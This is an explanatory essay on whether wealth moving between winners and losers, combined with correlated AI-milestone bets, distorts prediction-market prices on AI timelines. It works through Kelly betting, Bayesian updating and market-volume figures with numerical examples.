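# Whether wealth reallocation after correlated wins distorts prediction markets on AI timelines

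## How money sets a prediction market's price, and why bets on AI tend to win together

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen, such as a candidate winning an election, a central bank cutting interest rates, or a company having the best AI model at the end of the year. Economists like these markets because the prices can serve as forecasts. A trader who knows something has a reason to bet on it, and the bet moves the price towards what the trader knows. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that such markets could improve public and private decisions. The magazine Asterisk (2026) recounts that hope and tests it against today's exchanges.

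The exchanges also move money from traders who were wrong to traders who were right. This wealth reallocation gives the winners more to bet, so their opinions count for more in later prices. If the winners know more than the losers, the forecasts should improve. But bets on AI tend to win or lose together, so a trader can grow rich from what was really a single guess. Prices on when AI will reach some level may then lean towards that guess, whether or not the trader had good reasons for it.

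### Contracts, prices and the weight of money

The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. It trades between zero and $1, and people read its price as the market's probability of the event. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the example of a "yes" contract at 40 cents, which stands for a 40% chance. This reading makes sense because people who disagree with the price expect to gain by trading. Someone who puts the chance at 50% buys, expecting to gain 10 cents per contract. Someone who puts it at 30% sells, or buys the opposite "no" contract at about 60 cents. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances.

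Real prices are rougher than that. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is a market on the stock-market debut of the company that makes the Claude models. In early November 2026, a "yes" contract on a value between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents, and the "no" contract cost 37.3 cents, so anyone who bought both would have paid about $1.06 for a guaranteed $1. Buying "yes" on all eight outcomes would have cost $1.14. In a busy market, competing traders would shrink those gaps, but only about $319,000 had changed hands in this one since August. The market's page lists the leading outcome at 68%, while the midpoint between its buying and selling prices is 65.5%. With so little trading, a difference of three or four points between two readings means very little.

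A richer trader can move the price more than a poorer one with the same opinion. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 contracts at each of three prices, 40, 45 and 50 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 70% and has $400 buys the first batch, and the next buyer faces a price of 45 cents. A trader with the same opinion and $1,350 buys all three batches, and the next buyer has to pay more than 50 cents. The price stays up unless someone who disagrees has the money and the inclination to sell.

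Ada and Ben are the only traders in a market for a series of contracts on AI progress, and each starts with $1,000. Ada gives every contract an 80% chance of paying out, and Ben gives every one 20%. Both use Kelly betting, which means staking the fraction of one's wealth that maximises its expected logarithm. The price is then the average of their beliefs weighted by their money, which is 50 cents, and each of them stakes $600. If the first event happens, Ada has $1,600 and Ben has $400, so Ada's wealth share, her fraction of all the traders' money, rises from 50% to 80%. The next contract then opens at 68 cents, although neither of them has changed their beliefs.

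That rise of 18 cents is a wealth effect, meaning the price changed because the winners had more money to bet, while nobody's beliefs changed. An information effect is a price change that occurs because traders revise their beliefs after news. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben had not traded the first contract, and that Ben raised his estimate for the next one from 20% to 56% after seeing the event happen. If they had $1,000 each, the price would again be 68 cents. Someone who saw only the prices could not tell which effect had caused the rise.

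A price is distorted if it gives a view more weight than the evidence for it warrants. A wealth effect may or may not do this. If a single success is good enough evidence for Ada's view to deserve four fifths of the weight, then 68 cents is the right price and the transfer of money was useful. If her success was mostly luck, 68 cents is too high. A wealth effect can also combine with a change of belief. If Ben loses his $600 and also revises his estimate to 56%, the next price is 75 cents, and the same event has counted twice. Judging whether a price is distorted therefore requires a view of how strong the wins are as evidence.

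### Where winnings stay in the game

Wealth effects depend on winnings building up in the market. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading exchanges, pay out in dollars, which winners can leave in their accounts and bet again. But winners can also withdraw their money, and losers can add more from their salaries, which weakens the link between a trader's past wins and their current influence on prices. Manifold, where users write their own questions, uses play money. Successful traders build up balances there too, and because play money has little use besides betting, their winnings may stay in the market longer than dollars do.

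Metaculus users stake nothing, though people often call the site a prediction market. They enter a probability or a date, and the headline figure is a median of their forecasts. Someone who was right about ten AI benchmarks has no more influence on the eleventh question than a newcomer. Forecasts can move because people revise their beliefs or because different people take part, but not because wealth has shifted between them. That makes Metaculus a useful comparison for anyone who suspects that money distorts prices elsewhere.

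Because Metaculus doesn't use money, it also doesn't pay anyone to correct inconsistent forecasts. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, found that the site's forecast dates for a "weakly general" AI and a full general AI were about 57 months apart, while a separate question on the length of that gap stood at about 26 months. Some of this discrepancy may be harmless. Replies to the post pointed out that the median of a difference need not equal the difference of two medians, and that different people may answer each question. The post's writer was also unsure whether the questions defined the weaker system in the same way. On an exchange, a trader who found a real contradiction could make money by betting against it, which would reduce the inconsistency.

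### Milestone questions and timeline questions

AI questions come in two kinds. Milestone questions are about near-term results, such as whether a model will reach a benchmark score by a given date. Timeline questions are about when general or transformative AI will arrive. Most of the payouts come from milestone questions.

Kalshi has a current milestone market on which company's model will top the coding ranking of LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. LiveBench is a benchmark whose questions are regularly rewritten so that models cannot simply memorise the answers. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧*, reported that Anthropic's contract stood near 60 cents in late August, while a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Rich traders with a fixed opinion could produce this gap of about 25 points by holding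 the price up, but so could traders who simply knew more than the panel. These two figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Under the contract rules, all nine contracts expire worthless if a company that Kalshi does not list comes first. The panel put that chance at 9.5%, so anyone who agreed with the panel would expect the nine prices to add up to about 90 cents rather than a dollar.

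The best-known timeline question is probably the one on Metaculus about when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to unmask it over text, images and audio
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions
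- score at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a broad set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

The last two requirements are effectively benchmark milestones, so someone who is good at predicting benchmark scores should know something about the timeline question. The Turing test and the model car require other knowledge, though.

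Milestone contracts pay out within weeks or months, but a contract on general AI by some year in the 2030s may take many years to pay out. Traders will therefore have earned much of the money behind a timeline price elsewhere, and milestone questions are an obvious source. A trader who wins on coding rankings in December can put the winnings into a timeline contract in January, and years may pass before anyone learns whether the trader's opinion on timelines deserved the extra weight. This directly affects only timeline questions that trade as contracts, though it could affect the Metaculus question indirectly if its forecasters look at exchange prices.

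### Why the wins come together

Two bets are correlated when they tend to win or lose together because they share a cause. AI milestones share several such causes. A few laboratories produce most of the leading models, depend on the same kinds of chips, and train their models by similar methods. More computing power or a better training method tends to raise scores on coding, mathematics and reasoning tests at about the same time.

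A few companies dominate the LiveBench ranking. In August, according to 商傳媒, OpenAI's models held four of the top six places, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had ever led the ranking. The fifth-place model, from Abacus.AI, was a fine-tuned version of Kimi K3, the Chinese model in ninth, so the two were closely related. A single event can also affect many contracts at once. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, had to suspend it three days later because of US export controls, and brought it back on 1 July. During the suspension, every contract that depended on Anthropic having the best available model was exposed to a single US government decision.

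When AI milestones tend to arrive together, very good and very bad trading records become more common. Suppose ten milestone contracts each cost 50 cents and each event has a 50% chance. If the events are independent, someone who buys all ten will win nine or more about 1% of the time. Now suppose half of all years are fast years for AI, in which each milestone has a 90% chance of arriving, and half are slow years, in which each has a 10% chance. Each contract still has a 50% chance of winning, so 50 cents is still a fair price. But the buyer now wins nine or more contracts about 37% of the time, and one or none equally often, because all ten are in effect bets on whether the year will be fast.

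Nine wins out of ten may then reflect good judgement. The trader may have followed the spending on chips, understood the new training methods, and expected a fast year when the price implied even odds, in which case their view on the next question is worth listening to. Or they may have made one lucky call, which optimists about AI would make every year whatever the evidence, and which happened to be right this year. The account balance is the same in both cases, but the trader's other bets would help to distinguish them, especially successful bets *against* particular milestones in the same fast year, since a general optimist about AI would have lost money on those.

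### How much of the trading concerns AI

AI accounts for very little of the trading on Polymarket's international exchange, by the latest figures. Trackers do not usually give AI its own category, and the nearest one, "Tech", also covers other technology. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trading Volume by Week or Category* (2026) reports $39 million of Tech trading between 30 October and 28 November 2026, or 0.7% of the exchange's total. Some AI contracts may be listed under "Companies", which had another $29 million. If every contract in both categories concerned AI, the share would be only about 1.2%.

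The share is even smaller on Kalshi, which is far bigger. At the end of May, DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026) showed $3.8 million of Tech trading on Kalshi over 30 days, out of $8.4 billion, or about 0.05%. By November the tracker covered nine venues, and Tech made up about $1.2 million of roughly $2.5 billion in one day's trading, excluding multi-leg bets, again about 0.05%.

Sport accounts for most of the rest. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) found that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion to $53 billion, mostly because of sport. One American football game, Tampa Bay against Chicago, drew $63 million on Kalshi in a day in November, more than Polymarket's whole Tech category drew in a month. Politics is also large, with $2.7 billion traded on the midterm elections (Radde, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played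 Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*). By comparison, Asterisk found dozens of AI markets in data up to March 2026, with $25 million traded on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date.

These shares probably understate how much money is held in AI bets. The exchanges count each contract at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid, every time it trades. Kalshi's 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts settle 96 times a day, so the same dollars are counted repeatedly, while a contract on a year-end ranking can hold a trader's money for months. Even if AI's share on Kalshi were ten times larger, it would still be small.

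One wealthy trader can move the price more easily in a small market. Asterisk's writer, who used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus and now runs a company that sells AI forecasting, judged the AI markets too low in quality to guide decisions. He also suspected that some high-volume markets have only a handful of traders betting thousands of dollars each. He has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of prediction markets, but the market on Anthropic's valuation, where a guaranteed dollar cost $1.14, fits his description.

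The small size of AI markets is also a reason to worry less about correlated wins. A trader who made a fortune on football or cryptocurrency, or a newcomer with savings, can bring more money to an AI market than it has ever paid out. If many such people trade AI contracts, past luck on AI milestones will have little to do with who holds the money. But if most of the trading is left to a small group who follow AI closely, a single year of fast progress could shift a large part of that group's wealth to its optimists.

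## Theory: payouts that reward accuracy work like Bayesian learning

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) provides the best case for letting winners bet more. It proves that when every trader uses Kelly betting, the transfer of money from losers to winners changes the price exactly as Bayes' rule would, even if no individual trader revises their beliefs. Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

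### The Kelly stake

Suppose a contract costs m, and a trader with wealth W gives the event a probability p higher than m. She spends a fraction f of her wealth on fW/m contracts. If the event happens, she has W(1 − f + f/m), and if it doesn't, she has W(1 − f).

A trader who maximised her expected wealth would stake everything on any favourable bet, and her first loss would bankrupt her. Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, known as Kelly betting, avoids this because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Each bet multiplies wealth, so the logarithms of the multipliers add up, and over a long enough series a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone with the same beliefs who sizes bets differently.

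Leaving out the constant ln W, the quantity to maximise is

p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting its derivative with respect to f to zero gives

p(1 − m) / (m + f(1 − m)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f).

Multiplying out, most of the terms cancel and leave p = m + f(1 − m), so

f = (p − m)/(1 − m).

The fraction of money to stake is the gap between belief and price, divided by the gap between the price and $1. Ada, who thought each contract had an 80% chance of paying out when it cost 50 cents, should stake 0.30/0.50, or 60% of her money, which is where her $600 came from. A trader whose belief p is below the price m buys "no" contracts at 1 − m instead, and the same calculation gives a stake of (m − p)/m.

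These bets are large. The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* gives the example of someone offered even odds on an event they think is 60% likely. Under the formula, they would stake 20% of their net worth on a bet they think has a 40% chance of losing.

### The price as an average of beliefs

Spending fW at m per contract buys W(p − m)/(m(1 − m)) "yes" contracts. A trader whose belief is below the price buys W(m − p)/(m(1 − m)) "no" contracts, which is the same expression with its sign reversed. Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no", because the two buyers together put up the dollar that one of them will collect. The price therefore settles where the two totals are equal. Every trader's expression contains the factor m(1 − m), so it drops out, and what remains is

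m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where each w is a trader's wealth share and each p is that trader's belief. This is the money-weighted average that put Ada and Ben's first contract at 50 cents.

### Payouts as Bayes' rule

With the Kelly stake, the trader's final wealth is W × p/m after a "yes" and W × (1 − p)/(1 − m) after a "no". The same formulas hold for buyers of "no" contracts. Settlement therefore multiplies each trader's wealth by the probability she gave to the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability of that outcome.

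Suppose a forecaster thinks that one of the traders has the right probabilities but doesn't know which. She gives each trader a prior probability equal to their wealth share, so her probability for the event is the weighted average of theirs, which is m. If the event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability she gives each trader by p/m, the same factor by which the payout multiplies their wealth. The wealth shares after the payout therefore equal her posterior probabilities, and the next price equals her next forecast.

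Two traders, Fast and Slow, start with $1,000 each and bet on a series of unrelated AI milestones. Fast gives each milestone an 80% chance, Slow gives each a 40% chance, and neither ever changes their estimate. A "yes" contract on the first milestone costs 60 cents. Fast stakes half her money on 833 "yes" contracts, and Slow stakes a third of his on 833 "no" contracts. Suppose the first three milestones all happen.

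| Milestones reached | Fast's money | Slow's money | Fast's wealth share | Price of the next contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1/2 | 60.0 cents |
| 1 | $1,333 | $667 | 2/3 | 66.7 cents |
| 2 | $1,600 | $400 | 4/5 | 72.0 cents |
| 3 | $1,778 | $222 | 8/9 | 75.6 cents |

The ratio of Fast's money to Slow's doubles with each "yes", because she gave it twice the probability that he did. A "no" would divide the ratio by three, because she gave it 20% and he gave it 60%. If the fourth milestone failed, her share would fall from 8/9 to 8/11 and the price to 69 cents. The order of the results doesn't affect the final split.

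The whole rise from 60 to 75.6 cents is a wealth effect. A reasonable person who started out thinking Fast and Slow equally likely to be right would make the same revision after seeing three unconnected milestones arrive, so under these conditions the wealth effect isn't a distortion.

### How far the market can fall behind its best trader

The same algebra limits the market's total log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, added up over all the contracts. A forecast that gives 80% to an event that happens has a log loss of 0.223, and one that gives it 40% has a log loss of 0.916.

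After any number of contracts, a trader's wealth share is the share they started with, w, times all the multipliers so far. Each multiplier is the trader's probability of the actual outcome over the market's. Taking logarithms,

ln(final share) = ln w + (market's log loss) − (trader's log loss).

Nobody can own more than all the money, so the final share is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most zero. Rearranging,

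market's log loss ≤ trader's log loss + ln(1/w).

In the example, the market's loss is 1.245 and Fast's is 0.669. The gap is 0.575, below the limit of ln 2, or 0.693. The market's loss would have been 1.532 if both opinions had always counted equally, which would have kept the price at 60 cents. The transfer of money therefore improved the forecasts.

The limit on how far the market can fall behind any trader doesn't grow with the number of contracts. Among 100 equally rich traders it is ln 100, or about 4.6, which averages about 0.03 per contract over 150 contracts. Because the limit applies to every trader, it covers whoever turns out to be best, without anyone having to identify that trader in advance. Traders can change their forecasts as they like. The proof also assumes nothing about how outcomes arise, so the limit holds even if an adversary chooses them or they are correlated, though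 correlation changes what a run of wins is evidence of.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated such a market with 100 Kelly bettors, who started with equal money and held fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. They bet 150 times on an event whose true probability was 50%. The price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely, although no bettor's beliefs changed.

Early in the simulation, after the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those with beliefs near two thirds. The spread of wealth matched the probability distribution that a Bayesian with no initial opinion would have reached from the same 15 results. The average of that distribution is 11/17, so the price would have been about 65 cents for an event with a 50% chance. A fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 15 tosses about 15% of the time. Even a market that learns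 perfectly from its evidence will be wrong when that evidence is unrepresentative, which happens often when there are few results.

### How many results it takes

Economists have long argued that markets come to reflect good forecasts because good forecasters take money from bad ones, a process called market selection. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) makes this argument precise for traders who learn in different ways. It measures each trader's regret, which is how far their results fall short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. At any date, the logarithm of the ratio between two traders' wealth equals the logarithm of the starting ratio plus the difference in their regrets. A trader keeps a lasting share of the money only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount.

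A trader can therefore lose all their money even if their average shortfall against the best rival shrinks to zero over time, because the total shortfall can keep growing. In the model, this happens to some traders who face a Bayesian who learns faster and who started with a short list of possible probabilities that included the correct one. If the correct one is missing from the list, the Bayesian goes broke instead.

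These results hold in the long run, which can be very long. If milestones arrive 80% of the time, Fast typically builds a ten-to-one lead over Slow after about seven of them. Against a rival who says 70% instead of Slow's 40%, the same lead takes about 90 milestones. Unconnected milestones could therefore expose a badly wrong view of AI progress within a year or so, but they would take much longer to show which of two sensible views is more accurate.

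*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) tests how well money identifies the better forecaster by simulating a game played to 100 points. After every point, two models bet against each other on who would win the game. One model correctly gave each side a 50% chance of winning a point, and the other wrongly gave one side a 53% chance. The correct model finished with more money in only 55.1% of 10,000 games. When the true chance was 53% and the other model used 50%, the figure was 76.3%. Money became a better guide when each model carried its winnings into the next game. After five games, it identified the correct model more often than the average log loss or squared error did in 98 of 110 match-ups.

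### Money that moves before the event

In the 2012 result, traders settle one contract before they bet on the next. Beuoy extended the price formula to traders who already hold positions. In his example, Bob and Alice have $50 each and bet on a basketball game. Bob gives the home team an 80% chance of winning and Alice gives it 50%, so the price is 65 cents and Bob stakes $21.43. After the first quarter, Bob lowers his estimate to 50%. The price falls to 50 cents, leaving his holdings and cash worth about $45.

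Alice then raises her estimate to 80% at half-time, and Bob does the same a quarter later. They now agree, so they close out their bets, and Alice has 59% of the money whether or not the home team wins.

In markets on AI timelines, a trader who buys a contract on general AI can profit before the payout by selling once other traders come round to her view. Her profit rewards her for seeing good evidence first if that is what persuaded them, but if they were following a fashion, she has made money only by joining it early, and no payout will correct the mistake for years.

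### What the result assumes about stakes

*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, a 2006 paper by the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, found that prices are usually close to the average belief under a broad range of assumptions about traders. The Bayesian transfer of wealth depends much more on how people bet than the price formula does.

Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, worked out the price when traders care only about expected dollars and so stake everything they have. With Fast and Slow, the first contract would cost slightly less, 50 cents instead of 60, because $1,000 on each side balances at even odds. But after one "yes", Fast would have all $2,000 and Slow would be out of the market, whereas Bayes' rule would give Fast only two thirds of the weight on that evidence.

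Full Kelly stakes can also ruin good forecasters. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) simulated several ways of betting on 94,453 forecasts that 18 AI models made about Kalshi and Polymarket events. Their figures imply that Kelly stakes lost almost everything for four of the five forecasters they highlight, including two that were more accurate than the market. The fifth made about twelve times its stake. The researchers say this happens because Kelly betting is very sensitive to errors in the probabilities.

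In one of their worked examples, an event has three possible outcomes with true probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. The market gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster gives 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster is closer to the truth on squared error but can expect to lose money with Kelly stakes. The forecaster's expected log loss is worse than the market's, 2.73 against 2.09, because the forecaster gives only 4% to the most likely outcome. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem. Kelly payouts specifically reward low log loss, which heavily penalizes confident errors.

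People who know this tend to stake less. Some bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount (fractional Kelly betting), so their beliefs affect the price less than their wealth would suggest. Traders in the 2012 model also take the price as given and don't use it to infer what other people know. Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge that fully rational traders, who would make that inference, might not trade at all.

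### What it assumes about money coming in

The proof of the log-loss limit assumes that traders neither add nor withdraw money. Suppose that after three losses Slow adds $1,556 from his salary. He and Fast then have $1,778 each, and the next contract costs 60 cents, as it did before the three milestones. The price also returns to 60 cents if Fast instead withdraws $1,556 to buy a car.

If Slow topped up his account after every loss, the price would stay at 60 cents, and the market would fall a further 0.288 behind Fast with each "yes". After three, it would be 0.863 behind, past the limit of 0.693. The result may therefore hold only loosely on the dollar exchanges, where deposits weaken both the learning and the distortion.

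### Starting wealth as a prior

The prior in this version of Bayes' rule is the share of the money each trader happens to bring. If Fast had started with nine tenths of the money, about the share she reached in the table after three successes in a row, the first milestone contract would cost 76 cents before any milestone had resolved. Two failures in a row would then bring her back to an equal share with Slow, so evidence can correct a bad starting split, but only once milestones resolve.

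People who never trade get no weight. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) treats the money-weighted average as a benchmark that real prices need not match, and it reports large differences between traders and voters on every characteristic it observes. If the people who bet on AI are similarly unusual, the prior leans towards their views, and reallocation can only shift weight among opinions that traders have backed with money.

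That restriction can make reallocation harmful even when every trader uses Kelly stakes and nobody adds money. Suppose milestones really arrive 60% of the time. The opening price of 60 cents is then correct, though neither trader's own estimate is 60%. In the long run the money goes to Slow, whose estimate is slightly closer to the truth in log loss, but before then it swings widely between the two traders. After 100 milestones, the chance that the price is within 10 cents of the truth is only about 8%.

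In this case, an average that always weighted both traders equally would beat the market. Such cases may not be rare. In ProbabilitySports, an online forecasting contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the plain average of the entries did better than 99.7% of the participants. When a crowd outperforms nearly all its members, shifting weight towards the most successful ones can make it less accurate.

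## Theory: what changes when the winning bets were correlated

Fast took eight ninths of the money by being right about three independent milestones. Real AI milestones often share a cause, so three successes may reflect one piece of luck or judgement. This correlation does no harm if traders account for it in their bets, because payouts then still follow Bayes' rule. It does harm when traders overlook it, size several linked bets as if each were their only one, or bet their winnings on a question for which their record is weak evidence.

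### Linked bets that traders understand

Suppose the three milestones all depend on one new training method, so either all of them happen or none do, and Fast and Slow both know this. The first contract works as before. Fast gives it an 80% chance and Slow gives it 40%, and after a "yes" she has $1,333 and he has $667. But now both are certain that the other two milestones will happen, so the second and third contracts cost $1 each. Nobody can profit by trading at that price, so no more money moves, and Fast ends with two thirds of the money.

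Bayes' rule also gives two thirds. There was only one uncertain event, and Fast gave it twice the probability that Slow did, so the evidence favours her by 2 to 1.

The general argument uses the chain rule of probability: the chance of a whole sequence of results is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Each settlement multiplies a trader's wealth by her probability for the result, divided by the market's. If everyone's estimates take the earlier results into account, these factors multiply to give

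final wealth share = starting share × (trader's probability of the whole sequence) / (market's probability of the whole sequence).

For three independent successes, Fast's probability is 0.8³, or 51.2%, and Slow's is 0.4³, or 6.4%, which gives the ratio of 8 to 1. For three perfectly correlated successes, the probabilities are 80% and 40%, a ratio of 2 to 1. The formula is the same, and correlation affects the result only through the traders' later estimates.

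Bettors have good reason to make those estimates properly. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2008), in *On Directed Information and Gambling*, proved that a bettor on a series of dependent horse races grows her money fastest by dividing it among the horses in proportion to their chances given the results so far. *Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) reaches the same rule for races in which each result depends on the one before. Suppose there are two horses, the last winner wins again 80% of the time, and a winning bet on either horse pays back double the stake. A bettor who thinks the races are independent splits her money evenly and never gains or loses. A bettor who knows the pattern puts 80% on the last winner, and in the long run her money grows by about 21% per race.

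### What a run of linked wins is worth

Most AI milestones are probably partly correlated. Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*, model partial correlation with a hidden event that makes all the visible ones more likely. For AI, the hidden event could be a breakthrough in training. If Slow and Fast both believe the correlation is 0.5, Slow gives the breakthrough a 40% chance, and each milestone an 82% chance if it happens and 12% if it doesn't, which averages out at 40%. Fast gives the breakthrough an 80% chance, and each milestone 94% with it and 23% without it.

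The table below shows what happens after three successes out of three if both traders hold beliefs of this kind. The last column is the price of a fourth contract, on a milestone unconnected to the first three.

| Correlation between milestones | Chance of three successes if Slow is right | Ratio the evidence warrants, Fast to Slow | Wealth share Fast should have | Warranted price of the next contract |
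|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 8 to 1 | 89% | 75.6 cents |
| 0.2 | 12.6% | 4.6 to 1 | 82% | 72.9 cents |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 3 to 1 | 75% | 69.9 cents |
| 1 | 40% | 2 to 1 | 67% | 66.7 cents |

The second column shows how likely Fast is to win all three bets by luck. If Slow is right and the milestones are independent, the chance is about one in sixteen. If they are perfectly correlated, it rises to two in five, and few people would find her record remarkable.

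Medo and colleagues also offer a quick way to discount a set of correlated bets. With n bets and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the effective number of independent bets is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten bets with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more bets with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent bets can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here. In the earlier example of fast and slow years for AI, where each milestone had a 90% chance in a fast year and 10% in a slow one, the correlation is 0.64, so the ten contracts are equivalent to about 1.5 independent bets. The 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index had an average correlation of 0.322 between 2004 and 2007, so they were equivalent to about 2.9 independent investments.

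The formula measures how well a set of bets spreads risk, so it is only a rough guide to how much evidence the bets provide. It works well for three successes at a correlation of 0.5. The effective number is 1.5, and 1.5 independent successes would favour Fast by 2.8 to 1, close to the 3 to 1 in the table. For ten successes the formula understates the evidence, implying odds of 3.5 to 1 where the hidden-event model gives about 7.6 to 1. Both figures are far below the 1,024 to 1 that ten independent successes would justify.

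The effective number of independent bets adds up across groups that are independent of each other. If AI progress in one year were independent of progress in the next, ten contracts in each of four years, with a correlation of 0.5 within each year, would be worth about 7.3 independent bets. Forty such contracts in a single year would be worth slightly less than two. A trader who has done well in several years has therefore given more evidence of skill than one who won many bets in a single year.

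### Traders who treat linked results as separate

Now suppose the milestones are perfectly linked, but Fast and Slow don't realise it. They bet on the second and third contracts without taking the first result into account. Their money ends up split 8 to 1, although a single observation justifies only 2 to 1, and the next unconnected contract opens at 75.6 cents instead of 66.7. The extra 8.9 cents are a distortion because they come from counting one piece of evidence three times.

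The error grows quickly with the number of contracts. After ten perfectly linked successes, Fast would have 99.9% of the money and the next contract would open at about 80 cents. After ten linked failures, she would have three cents left out of the $2,000, and the next contract would open at about 40 cents. Under Bayes' rule, these prices would be 66.7 and 50 cents. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) shows a similar problem in statistics, where a Bayesian comparison can assign nearly all the probability to one model, and then to a different one when the data change slightly.

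In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people overlook such a link. They asked participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. In one round, these were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw those four numbers. The other saw the first computer's 12, followed by the average of 12 with each of the other three estimates: 10.5, 11 and 6.

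Both groups had the same information, because anyone in the second group could work backwards to the original numbers. Those numbers average 7.75, but simply averaging the four messages gives 9.88, because that counts the 12 several times. The researchers explained the set-up in detail and checked that participants understood it, but the second group still gave the repeated estimate too much weight on average. Most individuals either handled the correlation correctly or ignored it almost completely.

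The mistake nearly disappeared when participants had only two messages to combine. It also became rare when the same people saw both versions of the task, which drew their attention to the difference. Traders who follow AI closely know that the laboratories use similar chips and methods, so they may notice the most obvious links. But the researchers gave participants a diagram of the dependencies, and nobody gives traders one for AI milestones. Repeated news still distorted prices in a predictable direction when Enke and Zimmermann ran an experimental asset market.

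A trader who sees the link can make money from those who don't. Suppose a third trader, Link, also starts with $1,000. She gives the first milestone a 60% chance, and after it happens she is certain of the other two. She stakes everything on them and ends with $1,531 of the $3,000. The next unconnected contract, to which she again gives 60%, then costs 67.6 cents. It would have cost 71.3 cents if she had also overlooked the link, and 64.4 cents if all three traders had understood it. One well-informed trader who starts with a third of the money thus removes about half of the distortion. She doesn't remove all of it, because Fast still has eight times as much money as Slow. A real trader would also be less sure of the link and would stake less.

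Traders who overreact to linked results also lose money. Beuoy simulated 10,000 games in which a correct model traded against one that overweighted the last ten points, and the correct model finished with more money in 96% of them. Overreacting traders lose money this way only if the market includes someone with steadier and better estimates.

Smaller stakes also help. If Fast and Slow bet half the Kelly amount on each of the three linked contracts in turn, Fast ends with 73% of the money. If they bet a third of the Kelly amount, she ends with 66%, almost exactly what Bayes' rule gives for one result. But if the milestones were unconnected, the same stakes would leave her well short of the 89% that Bayes' rule gives for three independent results.

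Statisticians use much the same remedy. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) raises the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power, called the learning rate, and estimates the right power from the data. A power of one third would make three perfectly linked successes count as one. Nobody sets this rate in a market, and traders usually choose a Kelly fraction to limit their own risk of ruin.

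### Linked contracts that are open at the same time

Traders who understand that their bets are correlated can still make mistakes if they have to place them all at once. Many AI contracts refer to the same date, such as 31 December, so traders cannot wait for one result before betting on the next.

Suppose all three linked contracts are open at 60 cents. Under the formula for a single Kelly bet, Fast would stake half her money on each, or $1,500 in total, but she has only $1,000. So she and Slow both use half Kelly. She stakes $250 on each contract and he stakes $167 on the other side. Because the contracts are linked, her three stakes act as one $750 bet, which is larger than the $500 that full Kelly recommends for a single bet. All three milestones happen, and she ends with $1,500, or 75% of the money. Half Kelly on just one of the contracts would have given her 58%, and Bayes' rule gives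 her 67%.

Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount on each of n perfectly linked contracts is equivalent to staking nλ times the Kelly amount on one of them, so half Kelly is exactly right for two such contracts and too much for three. Overbetting also exaggerates losses. If all three milestones had failed, Fast would have kept an eighth of the money instead of the quarter implied by Bayes' rule.

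These payouts don't depend on whether the contracts are linked. Three unconnected successes would also leave Fast with three quarters of the money, which is less than the 89% they warrant. In the table above, the right share is 75% when the correlation is 0.5, so with a moderate correlation, separate half-Kelly stakes give Fast about the right share after three successes. The traders also can't fix the problem after the first contract has paid out. If both then realise that the other two milestones are certain, the prices go to $1, and Fast already owns contracts worth the full amount.

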